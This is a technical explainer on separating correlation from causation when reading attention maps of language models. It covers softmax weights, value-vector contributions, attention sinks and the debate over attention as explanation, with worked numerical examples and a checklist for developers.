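# Telling Correlation from Causation in Attention Visualisations of Language Models

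## What an attention map shows and when a reading of it is causal

An attention map displays the attention weights that a language model computes while producing its output. Each weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one piece of text receives when a part of the model updates its representation of another piece. Developers use these maps to find out why a model produced a particular output. A bright cell can seem to show the cause, such as a stray instruction in the prompt or one retrieved document out of ten. Whether the cell supports that conclusion depends on how the model computes the weights and what it does with them afterwards.

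### How a transformer computes the weights

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Data visualization empowers", which makes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The model turns each token into a vector, a stack of layers revises the vectors, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token from the vector at the last position. It picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

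The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on reverse-engineering transformers, use "read" and "write" for these two steps; the words stand for linear algebra and nothing more. A layer consists of several attention heads followed by a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part handles each position alone, so information moves between tokens only through the heads. A head gathers it by a weighted sum:

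softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, which the head computes by multiplying the residual stream by three learned matrices. A row of Q is a query, a row of K is a key, and a row of V is a value vector, which holds the information the head can take from that token. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, a score for how well the two match. The number of entries in a key vector is d, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total of the exponentiated scores in that row. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero.

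An attention map shows the output of the softmax, before it is multiplied by V and before a further matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The map therefore shows where a head attends but not what it passes on. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for analysing and modifying models from the inside, explains that queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it passes on.

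Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when nothing in the text fits its query. In many heads, most of that weight then goes to the first token, whatever it is (an attention sink). Softmax also gives the same result if a constant is added to every score in a row, so a row in which every key matched well can have the same weights as one in which none did. A weight of 0.6 therefore shows that a token received more attention than all the others in its row combined, but not that it matched the query well. Weights also shrink as the text grows. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt and the answer so far, the prompt would receive half the weight after 100 generated tokens and a fifth after 400, with no change in how the head treats any single token.

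### Common displays and what developers use them for

The simplest display is the heatmap, a grid with one row for each attending token and one column for each token that receives attention. BertViz, which Jesse Vig described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), instead shows the text twice, side by side, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Heavier lines mean larger weights, and each head has its own colour. When a user selects a token, BertViz also shades the other tokens by weight, as many later tools do.

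All such displays have to handle a large number of heads. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single prompt yields 144 maps. BERT-Large, a Google model of the same period, yields 384. BertViz has a "model view" that shrinks every head to a thumbnail. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pools many inputs. It gives each head one scatterplot, in which each token from about 200 sentences appears twice, once as a query and once as a key, and query–key pairs with high attention tend to lie close together. The fit is good but imperfect, with an average correlation between distance and query–key match of −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2. One researcher who tried the tool and was wary of distortion in such projections asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" AttentionViz also lets users hide the first token and then rescales the remaining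 lines to fill the gap, which changes the picture but not the model's computation.

The other way to make maps of long prompts legible is to average the weights. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) averages them over heads and over all the tokens in a block, so that one cell stands for a whole document in the prompt. But the average doesn't show how the weight is distributed across heads. With 12 heads, an average weight of 0.08 can come from one head that puts nearly all its weight on a token while the other eleven put almost none there, or from twelve heads that each put about 0.08 on it. The colours in that paper's heatmaps show the difference between two versions of the prompt, so a red cell means that a document's share of the attention rose, though the share may still be small.

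Developers and researchers use these displays for practical tasks. Four of the five researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed before building their tool wanted to spot irregular behaviour, and one hoped to notice "when the model is looking at the wrong thing". In retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, users usually want to know which document an answer came from. In a toy experiment, *CiteFix* (2025) gave a small model several documents about cricket. For each question, attention peaked around the passage with the relevant information, which suggested a way to correct wrong citations. For generated code, *TokenScope* (2026) displays the attention weights from each new token to the earlier text, either by head or grouped by syntactic unit, and lets users swap a token and regenerate the rest.

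Some uses of an attention map don't require a causal reading. *CodeTD* (2026) treats the map as a graph and measures how well the generated code connects to the prompt, because correct code tends to connect well and hallucinated code badly. Such a detector only has to predict errors reliably, so it would work just as well if weak connections were only a symptom of the error. A developer who wants to fix the error does need to know whether weak connections help cause it.

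### Four claims that one bright cell can suggest

Vig's best-known example shows how much a reader can take from a single cell. He gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". After "She", the continuation implied that the nurse was speaking; after "He", that the doctor was. In one attention head "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". A reader who sees the bright cell between "She" and "nurse" might conclude any of the following:

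1. The head reads from "nurse" when it updates "She".
2. The word "nurse" influences what the model writes next.
3. The link from "She" to "nurse" in this head carries that influence.
4. The head matters for the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

The map directly shows only that the head reads from "nurse". ("Nurse" here is shorthand for the vector at that position, which in later layers also holds material from other tokens.) Finding out whether the word influences the output requires replacing it and comparing continuations. The word could act through any of the other 143 heads, so neither a bright cell nor a dark one in this head settles the matter. Testing whether the influence passes through this head requires keeping the sentence unchanged and cutting the head's connection to "nurse". If the continuation stays the same after the cut but changes when the noun is replaced,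 the influence passed through another part of the model. Whether the head matters for pronouns in general has to be tested on many sentences, because a head can be important on average but have no effect in this sentence, or be decisive here and useless elsewhere.

Vig carefully wrote that the pattern "suggests" that the model "may encode" gender bias. His comparison does contain one experiment, in which he changed the pronoun and both the continuation and the attention pattern changed. The pronoun therefore influences both, but the comparison doesn't show that the new pattern caused the new continuation, because one change can have two effects without either causing the other.

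*When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025) is less careful. It studies a system that writes code reviews with the help of retrieved examples, and presents attention-based scores as showing which input tokens the model "relies on". In its main illustration, a retrieved review recommends a null check and the scores on that review are high, which the paper takes as a demonstration that the model makes effective use of the retrieved text. The paper may be right, but the prompt also contained the code under review, and the model might have asked for a null check based on the code alone. Removing only that recommendation and running the case again would show whether it affected the output.

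*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model with a loss function that rewards attention to passages marked as conflicting, then shows a heatmap in which those passages have become brighter. The paper interprets this as the model learning to "allocate more computational resources" to them. Taken literally, this is wrong, because standard attention does the same amount of arithmetic for a token whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.01. The loss function rewarded higher weights directly, so the brighter cells confirm that training raised them, but don't show whether the model's answers now depend more on the marked passages.

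### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. The paper uses aspirin as an example, and extending that example slightly shows why the levels matter.

People who have just taken an aspirin are more likely to have a headache than people who have not, because headaches lead people to take aspirin. This is an association, written P(headache | aspirin), the probability of a headache among people seen taking aspirin. An intervention would give people aspirin whether or not they wanted it and count the headaches an hour later, which is written P(headache | do(aspirin = taken)). *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes do(X = x) as forcing X to the value x instead of letting its usual causes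 determine it. In this example the association and the effect of the intervention are opposite, since aspirin is associated with headaches but relieves them. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. If Ann took an aspirin at noon and her headache was gone by one, the counterfactual question is whether it would have gone without the aspirin. A trial with thousands of patients gives an average effect, which does not settle the question for Ann.

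Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the same ladder to language models. Their rule is that evidence from one level does not license claims on the next. A method that only computes statistics from ordinary runs of a model yields associations, however its users word the result, and an attention map from an ordinary run falls on that level. Replacing "nurse" in the prompt is an intervention on the input, do(x = x′). Cutting the link is do(Aᵢⱼ = 0), where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. Removing the head overwrites its whole output. In each case the effect is a difference, which Zhang and colleagues write as

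ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is some score of interest, such as the probability of a particular next token, o is the part of the computation under test and õ is its replacement.

Researchers often confuse the levels, or at least write as if they do. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and language models did most of the annotation. The count also relies on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false findings. A developer looking at an attention map without a methods section has even less to check their wording against.

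A developer who is debugging usually wants to know why the model gave *this* answer to *this* prompt, which is a counterfactual question. Anyone with access to the model can run the same prompt again and change one thing. Joshi and colleagues hold that the standard ways of overwriting internal values still do not produce true counterfactuals, because they lack a model of which background factors stay fixed. This objection seems strongest when the developer is testing a concept, such as "the model's idea of location". For a single attention weight in a run without random sampling, the prompt and the model's parameters fix everything else, so a second run does answer the question, but only for the replacement value the developer chose.

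### Part of the computation, yet no measure of its effect

It would be a mistake to conclude that attention weights are mere symptoms, like a barometer reading before a storm. Moving the needle of a barometer does nothing to the weather. Changing an attention weight can change the output, because the weight is a term in the calculation. The head's output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ W

where vⱼ is the value vector of token j and W is the output matrix. Setting Aᵢⱼ to zero, with the other weights left alone, removes exactly Aᵢⱼ vⱼ W from that sum. In this sense every non-zero weight takes part in producing the output.

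The weight is only one factor in how much the removal matters. If vⱼ is close to zero, a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the head's output. If a later layer cancels what the head wrote, even a large contribution has no effect; Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason why high magnitude "does not guarantee causal necessity". Conversely, a weight of 0.05 on a large value vector can change which of two closely matched next tokens the model predicts. The map records the value that a cause took in one run, but the cause's effect is the difference between two runs. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) calls causal explanations from attention layers over text impossible, which is a stronger claim than this arithmetic supports.

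### Faithful and plausible explanations

The gap is easy to miss because a map can look right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The cell between "She" and "nurse" is highly plausible because a human reader would connect the two words. It accurately records where one head attends, but we don't know whether it faithfully explains why GPT-2 continued the way it did until someone tests it.

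Jacovi and Goldberg treat every heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and they hold attention to the same standard even though it is part of the model. They argue that people cannot judge a heatmap's faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Nor does a heatmap have to be faithful to help users perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlights within each heatmap were chosen at random.

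## Checking what the attention weights leave out

A developer who can run the model can check more than the visualisation, because the run that produces the attention weights also produces the value vectors, each head's output and the residual stream. A few lines of arithmetic on these numbers can reveal most of the reasons a large weight might not have a large effect. Measuring influence still requires an intervention, but the arithmetic helps the developer choose which cells of the attention map are worth intervening on.

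### The size and direction of the value vector

Suppose a model has to classify the two-word review "not good" as positive or negative. At the last position, one attention head gives 0.70 of its weight to the start token (a marker that many models place before the text), 0.20 to "not" and 0.10 to "good". A convenient measure of the head's effect is the model's score for the word "positive" minus its score for "negative", taken just before the final softmax. Apart from a last normalisation step, this difference is a linear function of the residual stream. The developer can therefore pass each token's value vector through the head's output matrix and project the result onto the direction that increases the difference. This shows how much each token would change the difference if its attention weight were 1. Suppose the results are +0.1 for the start token, −4.0 for "not" and +2.0 for "good".

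| Token | Attention weight | Value, projected on the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.70 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| "not" | 0.20 | −4.0 | −0.80 |
| "good" | 0.10 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.53 |

The head pushes the verdict towards negative by 0.53 because of "not". The start token is the brightest on the heatmap but contributes least, with seven times the weight of "good" and about a third of its contribution. The heatmap also doesn't show the direction of each contribution, so "not" and "good" appear in the same colour even though they push the verdict in opposite directions.

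An attention weight can be misleading because of the value vector's length or its direction. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed correcting for length by measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the norm of the weighted vector, instead of the weight α, where f(x) is the value vector after the output matrix. This takes little compute and identifies tokens whose vectors are close to zero, such as the start token in the example. But it ignores direction, so two long vectors that point opposite ways both rank high even if they cancel out.

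Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

Here ṽⱼ is the value vector of token j after multiplication by the output matrix, and oᵢ is the output at position i. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The terms for all tokens sum to 1, and a negative term means that the token's vector points against the output. If the score were the only dimension in the toy example, the terms would be about −0.13 for the start token, 1.51 for "not" and −0.38 for "good".

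In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the attention weight alone accounts for 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. The first token is responsible for much of that failure. Without it, the weight accounts for 45%, the weight times the length for 58%, and the weight times the cosine for 83%. Direction therefore matters more than length for ordinary tokens, which is a good reason not to stop at the norm. There is something circular about these percentages, since a contribution is by definition the product of the three factors. The regression only shows which factors vary enough to matter. (Cunningham and Cirone also removed tokens to see what happened to the model's predictions, and contributions identified the important tokens better than weights did.)

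The projection in the table seems the better choice for debugging one answer. Contribution weights measure each token against the output of the attention layer or head, which may be mostly unrelated to the answer.

### When a position no longer stands for its word

Attention maps label their columns with words, but these labels are strictly accurate only in the first layer. Each layer adds information from earlier positions to the vector at every position. After a few layers, the vector at "good" may represent something closer to "not good", and its projection on the score would then be negative. A bright cell on "good" in layer 20 shows that the head drew on that position, but not whether it used the adjective, the negation, or the fact that the phrase ends there.

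*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector. Through the first three layers, a position's own word was always the largest contributor. From about that depth on, other tokens contributed heavily and could outweigh the original word, but the word's identity could often still be recovered from the vector.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in left-to-right language models, the vector at each position loses information about the current word with depth and gains information about the next word. In the upper layers, a column labelled "good" may therefore have more to do with what the model expects after "good". Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so I wouldn't carry their layer numbers over to a model with 80 layers, although the mechanism follows from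 the architecture.

The developer can check a column label by changing a neighbouring word while keeping the word of interest the same. For example, they can run "very good" and "not good" and compare the value vector at "good" in the two runs. If its projection on the score is +2.0 both times, the label is about right. If it is +2.0 after "very" and −1.5 after "not", the column reflects the whole phrase, and a statement about the word "good" alone would be wrong.

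### Routes that the map does not show

Mixing also means that a token can matter without receiving any attention from the position that produces the answer. Suppose the review goes on for another sentence. A head in layer 3 copies "not" into the position of "good", and a head in layer 9 carries the result from there to the last position. "Not" is dark in the layer-9 map, although it may have determined the verdict. Information already at a position stays there without attention, because the residual stream carries it to later layers.

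A head's output is only one term in the sum that forms the residual stream. If the rest of the model contributes +3.0 to the score in the toy example, this head's −0.53 lowers the total to +2.47, and the verdict stays positive. The developer can compare the head with the rest of the model by projecting the output of every head and feed-forward layer onto the score, as with the value vectors. The sum is exact if the developer holds the scaling factor of the final normalisation at its value from that run. It includes only the direct contribution of each part, so it leaves out any effect a head has by changing what later layers compute.

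Feed-forward parts can even produce the bright cells themselves. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed certain tokens through DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model. Up to layer 22 these tokens looked ordinary, with hidden states, keys and values of average length. After that layer they drew heavy attention from later tokens. The change happened in the feed-forward part of layer 22, where vectors that bore little resemblance to the start token's vector went in and vectors pointing in almost exactly the same direction as the start token's came out. A developer who sees the bright column in layer 25 will not find its origin in that layer's attention weights. Layer 22 does not fully explain the change either, since the affected tokens already formed a separate cluster by layer 19.

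### Averaging over heads

Averaging attention weights over heads hides which head holds the weight. It also counts every head equally, because each head's weights sum to 1 whether the head writes a long vector or almost nothing. Suppose the toy model has a second head, with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 on the same three tokens and value vectors worth only +0.05 each on the score. The averaged weights are then 0.375, 0.125 and 0.50, which makes "good" the brightest token. But the contributions, summed over both heads, are about +0.07, −0.80 and +0.25, so "not" still has the largest effect. Cunningham and Cirone avoid this problem by measuring every head against the layer's combined output, so a head that writes almost nothing barely counts.

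Heads in real models differ this much. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) sorted the heads of several LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models by the position that most often made the largest contribution. In some heads this was the current token, in others it was the attention sink, and in the rest no position stood out. Heads dominated by the current token made up only 5.8% to 17.2% of the total, and which of the other two types was more common depended on the model.

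*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between heads in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Heads that put about 80% of their image attention on sinks gave the object in question a tenth of what it would get if attention were spread evenly, while heads that put less than half on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times that even share. Averaging across heads mixes those that locate the object with those that mostly attend elsewhere. Plotting the heads separately, sorted by the length of their output vectors, shows whether a pattern in the average comes from many heads or only a few.

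### Where attention sinks appear

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The brightest column in a typical attention map is therefore this token, known as a sink. The usual explanation is that a head whose query matches nothing puts its weight on the sink because the sink's value vector is very short, so it adds little to the head's output. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in five models, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one in the same head.

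The sink does not depend on the start marker. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when Llama-2-7B was run without one, the first position still had a sink score of 0.93, against 0.0005 at position 15. A developer who leaves the marker out will see a bright column on the first real word of the prompt, such as "Summarise" or a customer's name. Su and colleagues also list delimiters and words with little meaning as common sinks, along with the separator and classification markers in older models such as BERT.

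Sinks can also appear far into a text. Wong and colleagues followed sinks in DeepSeek-14B at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. These later sinks lasted for 2 to 22 layers. Several Qwen families also had them, while LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had only the kind that forms early and persists. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) adds that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs a different measure of sinks, and that Qwen3.6 has no single layer at which a persistent sink forms. A list of sinks made for one model is therefore not safe to reuse on another.

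Fixed thresholds are a poor way to find attention sinks in short prompts. Su and colleagues flag a token as a sink if its column in the attention map sums to more than τ times the average column sum, and they give 1,000 as an example of τ. But each row sums to 1, so the average column sum is 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens. With that setting, the rule cannot flag a sink in a prompt of fewer than 1,000 tokens. The average weight that a token receives from the positions after it is easier to compare across prompts.

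A more informative test is to change the question in the prompt. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues replaced the question about an image with a generic prompt, the sinks in the later layers stayed much the same, with an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A column that stays bright whatever the question can hardly explain the model's answer to a particular one, though the model may still depend on it to function.

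### One visual pattern, two computations

Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that attracts heavy attention and carries little information. An attention map can show only the heavy attention. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that how much information the token carries has to be checked separately, because two different operations can produce the same bright column in the map. In a null operation, the head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing. In a shared update, which they call broadcast, the token's value vector is of ordinary size and the head adds roughly the same vector to every position.

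They first trained small models on artificial tasks that required either a null operation or a broadcast. In the null-operation task, a head had to leave some tokens unchanged and act on the rest. The tokens to leave unchanged put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, and the others put 1.2% there. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting it to zero made no practical difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.02 to 0.50, so the large attention weight had little effect only because the sink's value was close to zero. In the broadcast task, the model had to add a transformed copy of one token to every position, and the sink's value vector was as long as any other.

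This gives two diagnostics:

- The norm ratio is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the average length of the other tokens' value vectors in that head. Fesser and colleagues count a ratio of 0.2 or less as a null operation and 0.5 or more as a shared update.
- The rank of the update shows whether all positions received the same thing. Stack the vectors that the head adds at each position into a matrix. If they are all multiples of one vector, the matrix has rank 1.

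The norm ratio provides most of the evidence. If nearly all attention goes to one token with a value vector of ordinary size, the update must be close to rank 1, because each row is roughly that vector times a weight. A low rank mainly confirms that the remaining tokens added little.

DINOv2-G, a large image model, had both kinds of sink, with null operations in the early and middle layers and shared updates in deeper ones. Interventions matched these labels, since zeroing the value of a null-type sink barely changed the model's final representation of the image, while zeroing that of a shared-type sink changed it substantially. But replacing a shared-type sink's value with the one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. The shared update was thus largely the same for every image, more like a constant offset than information about the picture,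 so even a sink with a large effect may add nothing specific to the input.

This evidence comes from artificial tasks and vision transformers, in which every position can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues did not test language models. The same calculation works for language models, but the cut-offs may not apply. Mudarisov and colleagues report ratios of 0.05 to 0.30, which would put some language-model sinks in the gap between the two classes.

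### Sinks contribute little, but they are not inert

Even with value vectors that short, sinks in language models seem to affect the output. In Llama-3.1-8B the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average and makes 0.142 of the contribution, which is a fifth of its attention share but still a seventh of the total. Cunningham and Cirone then shrank the sink's value vector step by step towards zero in layers 2 to 30, using 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose steadily as the vector shrank. It should have changed little if the sink only absorbed spare attention.

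Their explanation lies in the vector's direction. The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to lean the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the sink's leans against them at about −0.2. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add up to a drift, and the sink cancels part of it. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that the sink points slightly against the other tokens in all five of their models. One consequence is that a head's output is smallest when the sink gets most of the attention but not all of it. Cunningham and Cirone approximate the length of the output by

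‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where α is the sink's weight, s the length of its value vector, κ the typical length of what the other tokens supply, and γ the dot product between the two, which is negative. With κ = 1, s = 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2, γ is −0.04 and the minimum falls at α ≈ 0.93. A slightly dimmer sink can therefore mean a quieter head.

The rise in perplexity is good evidence that Llama depends on the sink's value vector. It is weaker evidence for the cancellation explanation, because Llama was trained with that vector and might do badly after any change to 29 layers at once.

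In the vision-language study by Zhang, Martin and colleagues, removing visual sinks drastically changed the attention maps of four models but moved their accuracy by at most three points. The study counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention and lay outside the object that the question was about. The keys of these tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. Removing the component along that direction from the keys, with queries and values untouched, removed the sinks. In the four models, which had visual sinks and full attention in every layer, the image token with the most attention had never been on the object. Afterwards it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images. The object had not gained any attention, and ranked first in those images only because the sinks no longer outranked it.

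The two results are consistent, given where the attention went. In the vision-language models, it went back to the text sink, whose value vector points in a similar direction to those of the visual sinks. The visual sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, while the text sink supplied 38% to 66% in the same layers. Removing a visual sink therefore took away only a small contribution similar to the text sink's, whereas Cunningham and Cirone shrank the main sink's contribution and put nothing in its place.

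The norm ratio is worth computing because Gemma-4, a family of Google models, is an exception to the pattern in the other families. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, so the question often cannot attend to the text sink. In those layers the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output, and removing them changed the model's output far more than in the other families. The bright spots look alike in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and the difference shows only in the value vectors. A tool that automatically hides sinks would therefore hide most of the attention output in those Gemma-4 layers.

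### A checklist before interpreting a map

A cell that passes these checks is a good candidate for an intervention, and no substitute for one.

1. Find out which layer and head the map shows. If it is an average, plot the heads separately and note how long each head's output is.
2. Change what the prompt asks while keeping its layout. Treat columns that stay bright as sinks, wherever they are in the text.
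3. Choose a score that matches the question, and multiply each weight by the projected value. Keep the sign, and include some dark cells.
4. For each sink, compare the length of its value vector with the others in that head. If it is not much shorter, check whether every position receives the same update.
5. Above the first few layers, change a neighbouring word and see whether the value vector at the bright position changes. If it does, describe the cell as a position or a phrase.
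6. Compare the head's contribution to the score with those of the other heads and the feed-forward parts.

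## Judging how far attention weights predict influence on the output

It is impractical to intervene on every attention weight in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads that each compute about half a million weights on a 1,000-token prompt. Large weights would still be useful if they pointed to the tokens most worth testing. To do that, they only have to rank tokens roughly as an ablation would, even if they don't cause anything themselves. An ablation removes a token, a link or a head, or replaces it with a neutral substitute, and measures what changes. Researchers have measured this agreement since 2019, and their results range from close to chance to about as good as a few dozen ablations. Much of the difference comes from how they combine the heads.

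### The 2019 debate

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models very different from today's. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and keep a vector for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

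"Attention is not Explanation" first compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the recurrent models, the average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset. The rankings agree on 72% of pairs at 0.44 and on 52.5% at 0.05, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The lowest average came from a dataset of posts about hockey and baseball, which the model classified very well.

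Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Its weaker agreement with attention therefore can't be explained just by importance measures never agreeing with each other. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and agreement between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average. That result gets less notice than the paper's title, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from mixing words before the attention layer.

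For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and overwrote its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". They found a different set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the weights at random moved the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if the prediction stays the same whether the heatmap highlights "waste" or "was", neither heatmap can be said to show the reason for it.

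Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers and recorded the effect on the decision. Later accounts of their result differ. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a weak correlation between weight and effect, and say that removing some low-attention tokens did the most damage. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that the weights predicted the effect of erasing them, but that gradients predicted it better. The second account is closer to the original paper, which concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

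Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that the second test detaches the weights from the model that computes them. A model learns its attention layer together with everything else, so it might never produce the weights that a researcher picks freely for one text. They thought it fairer to train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention. They also pointed out that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what "explanation" means. Finding a second set of weights with the same prediction shows that the first set is not the only possible account, but the first set could still be a reasonable one.

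Grimsley and colleagues borrowed a standard from the philosophy of science. An intervention supports a causal claim only if it is surgical, meaning that it changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. By that standard, overwriting an attention weight in a fixed model tests the weight's effect on the output, even if the new value is unnatural. Retraining the model does not, because it changes every other parameter as well. Neither method tests the effect of a word, which requires changing the text.

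None of these results transfers directly to current language models, and it isn't obvious whether they would overstate or understate how well attention weights predict influence there. The old classifiers had one attention layer directly before the answer, so a weight had a short, visible path to the output. In a transformer, the path runs through dozens of layers with many heads each, so there are more ways for a weight to have no effect on the output. But a developer now has a thousand heads to choose from, and some may track influence well even if the average head does not. A classifier that already assigns "negative" a 99% probability will also barely react to any single change, whereas the probability of a generated sentence can fall a long way.

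### Learning a coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider whether some heads track influence better than others. They divide a prompt into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and call a source influential if removing it makes the model's original answer less probable. They use two measurements to evaluate any method that scores each source.

The *top-k drop* removes the k sources with the highest scores and records the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

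log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k sources)

Here X is the input and Y is the model's original answer. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests a method's scores across all the sources. To compute it, researchers remove random subsets of the sources, add up the scores of those that remain, and check whether higher sums go with higher probabilities of the original answer. Suppose a prompt contains three documents, and a method scores A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and C at 0.1. If those scores are accurate, the original answer should be more probable when A and B remain (a sum of 0.9) than when B and C remain (0.4).

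| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The LDS is the rank correlation between the last two columns. It is 0.8 here because the method ranks only the first two rows in the wrong order. If the answer has a probability of 0.85 with all three documents present, the top-1 drop is ln 0.85 − ln 0.10, or about 2.1.

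Their method, AT2 (short for "Attribution with Attention"), computes the score of a source s as

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

where the sum runs over every head h in every layer l. Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that the source's tokens receive in that head, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is a coefficient for the head. Setting all the coefficients equal gives plain averaged attention, and training starts from exactly that point. It takes 2,000 example prompts and, for each of them, 32 random ablations in which every source has an even chance of disappearing. The coefficients then shift until the summed scores correlate as well as possible with the measured probabilities. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring the sources of a new answer afterwards needs no ablations at all.

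The comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on summarisation, question answering and questions of opinion. For the reasoning model, the sources included its own intermediate reasoning. Learned attention consistently beat averaged attention on both measures. It performed about as well as direct ablation, which fits a separate model to each answer and needed at least 32 runs per answer to do as well. Averaged attention performed worst on Phi-3.5-mini. This is consistent with earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which averaging did nearly as well as ablation for some models and badly for others. A good result on one model therefore doesn't justify relying on averages for another.

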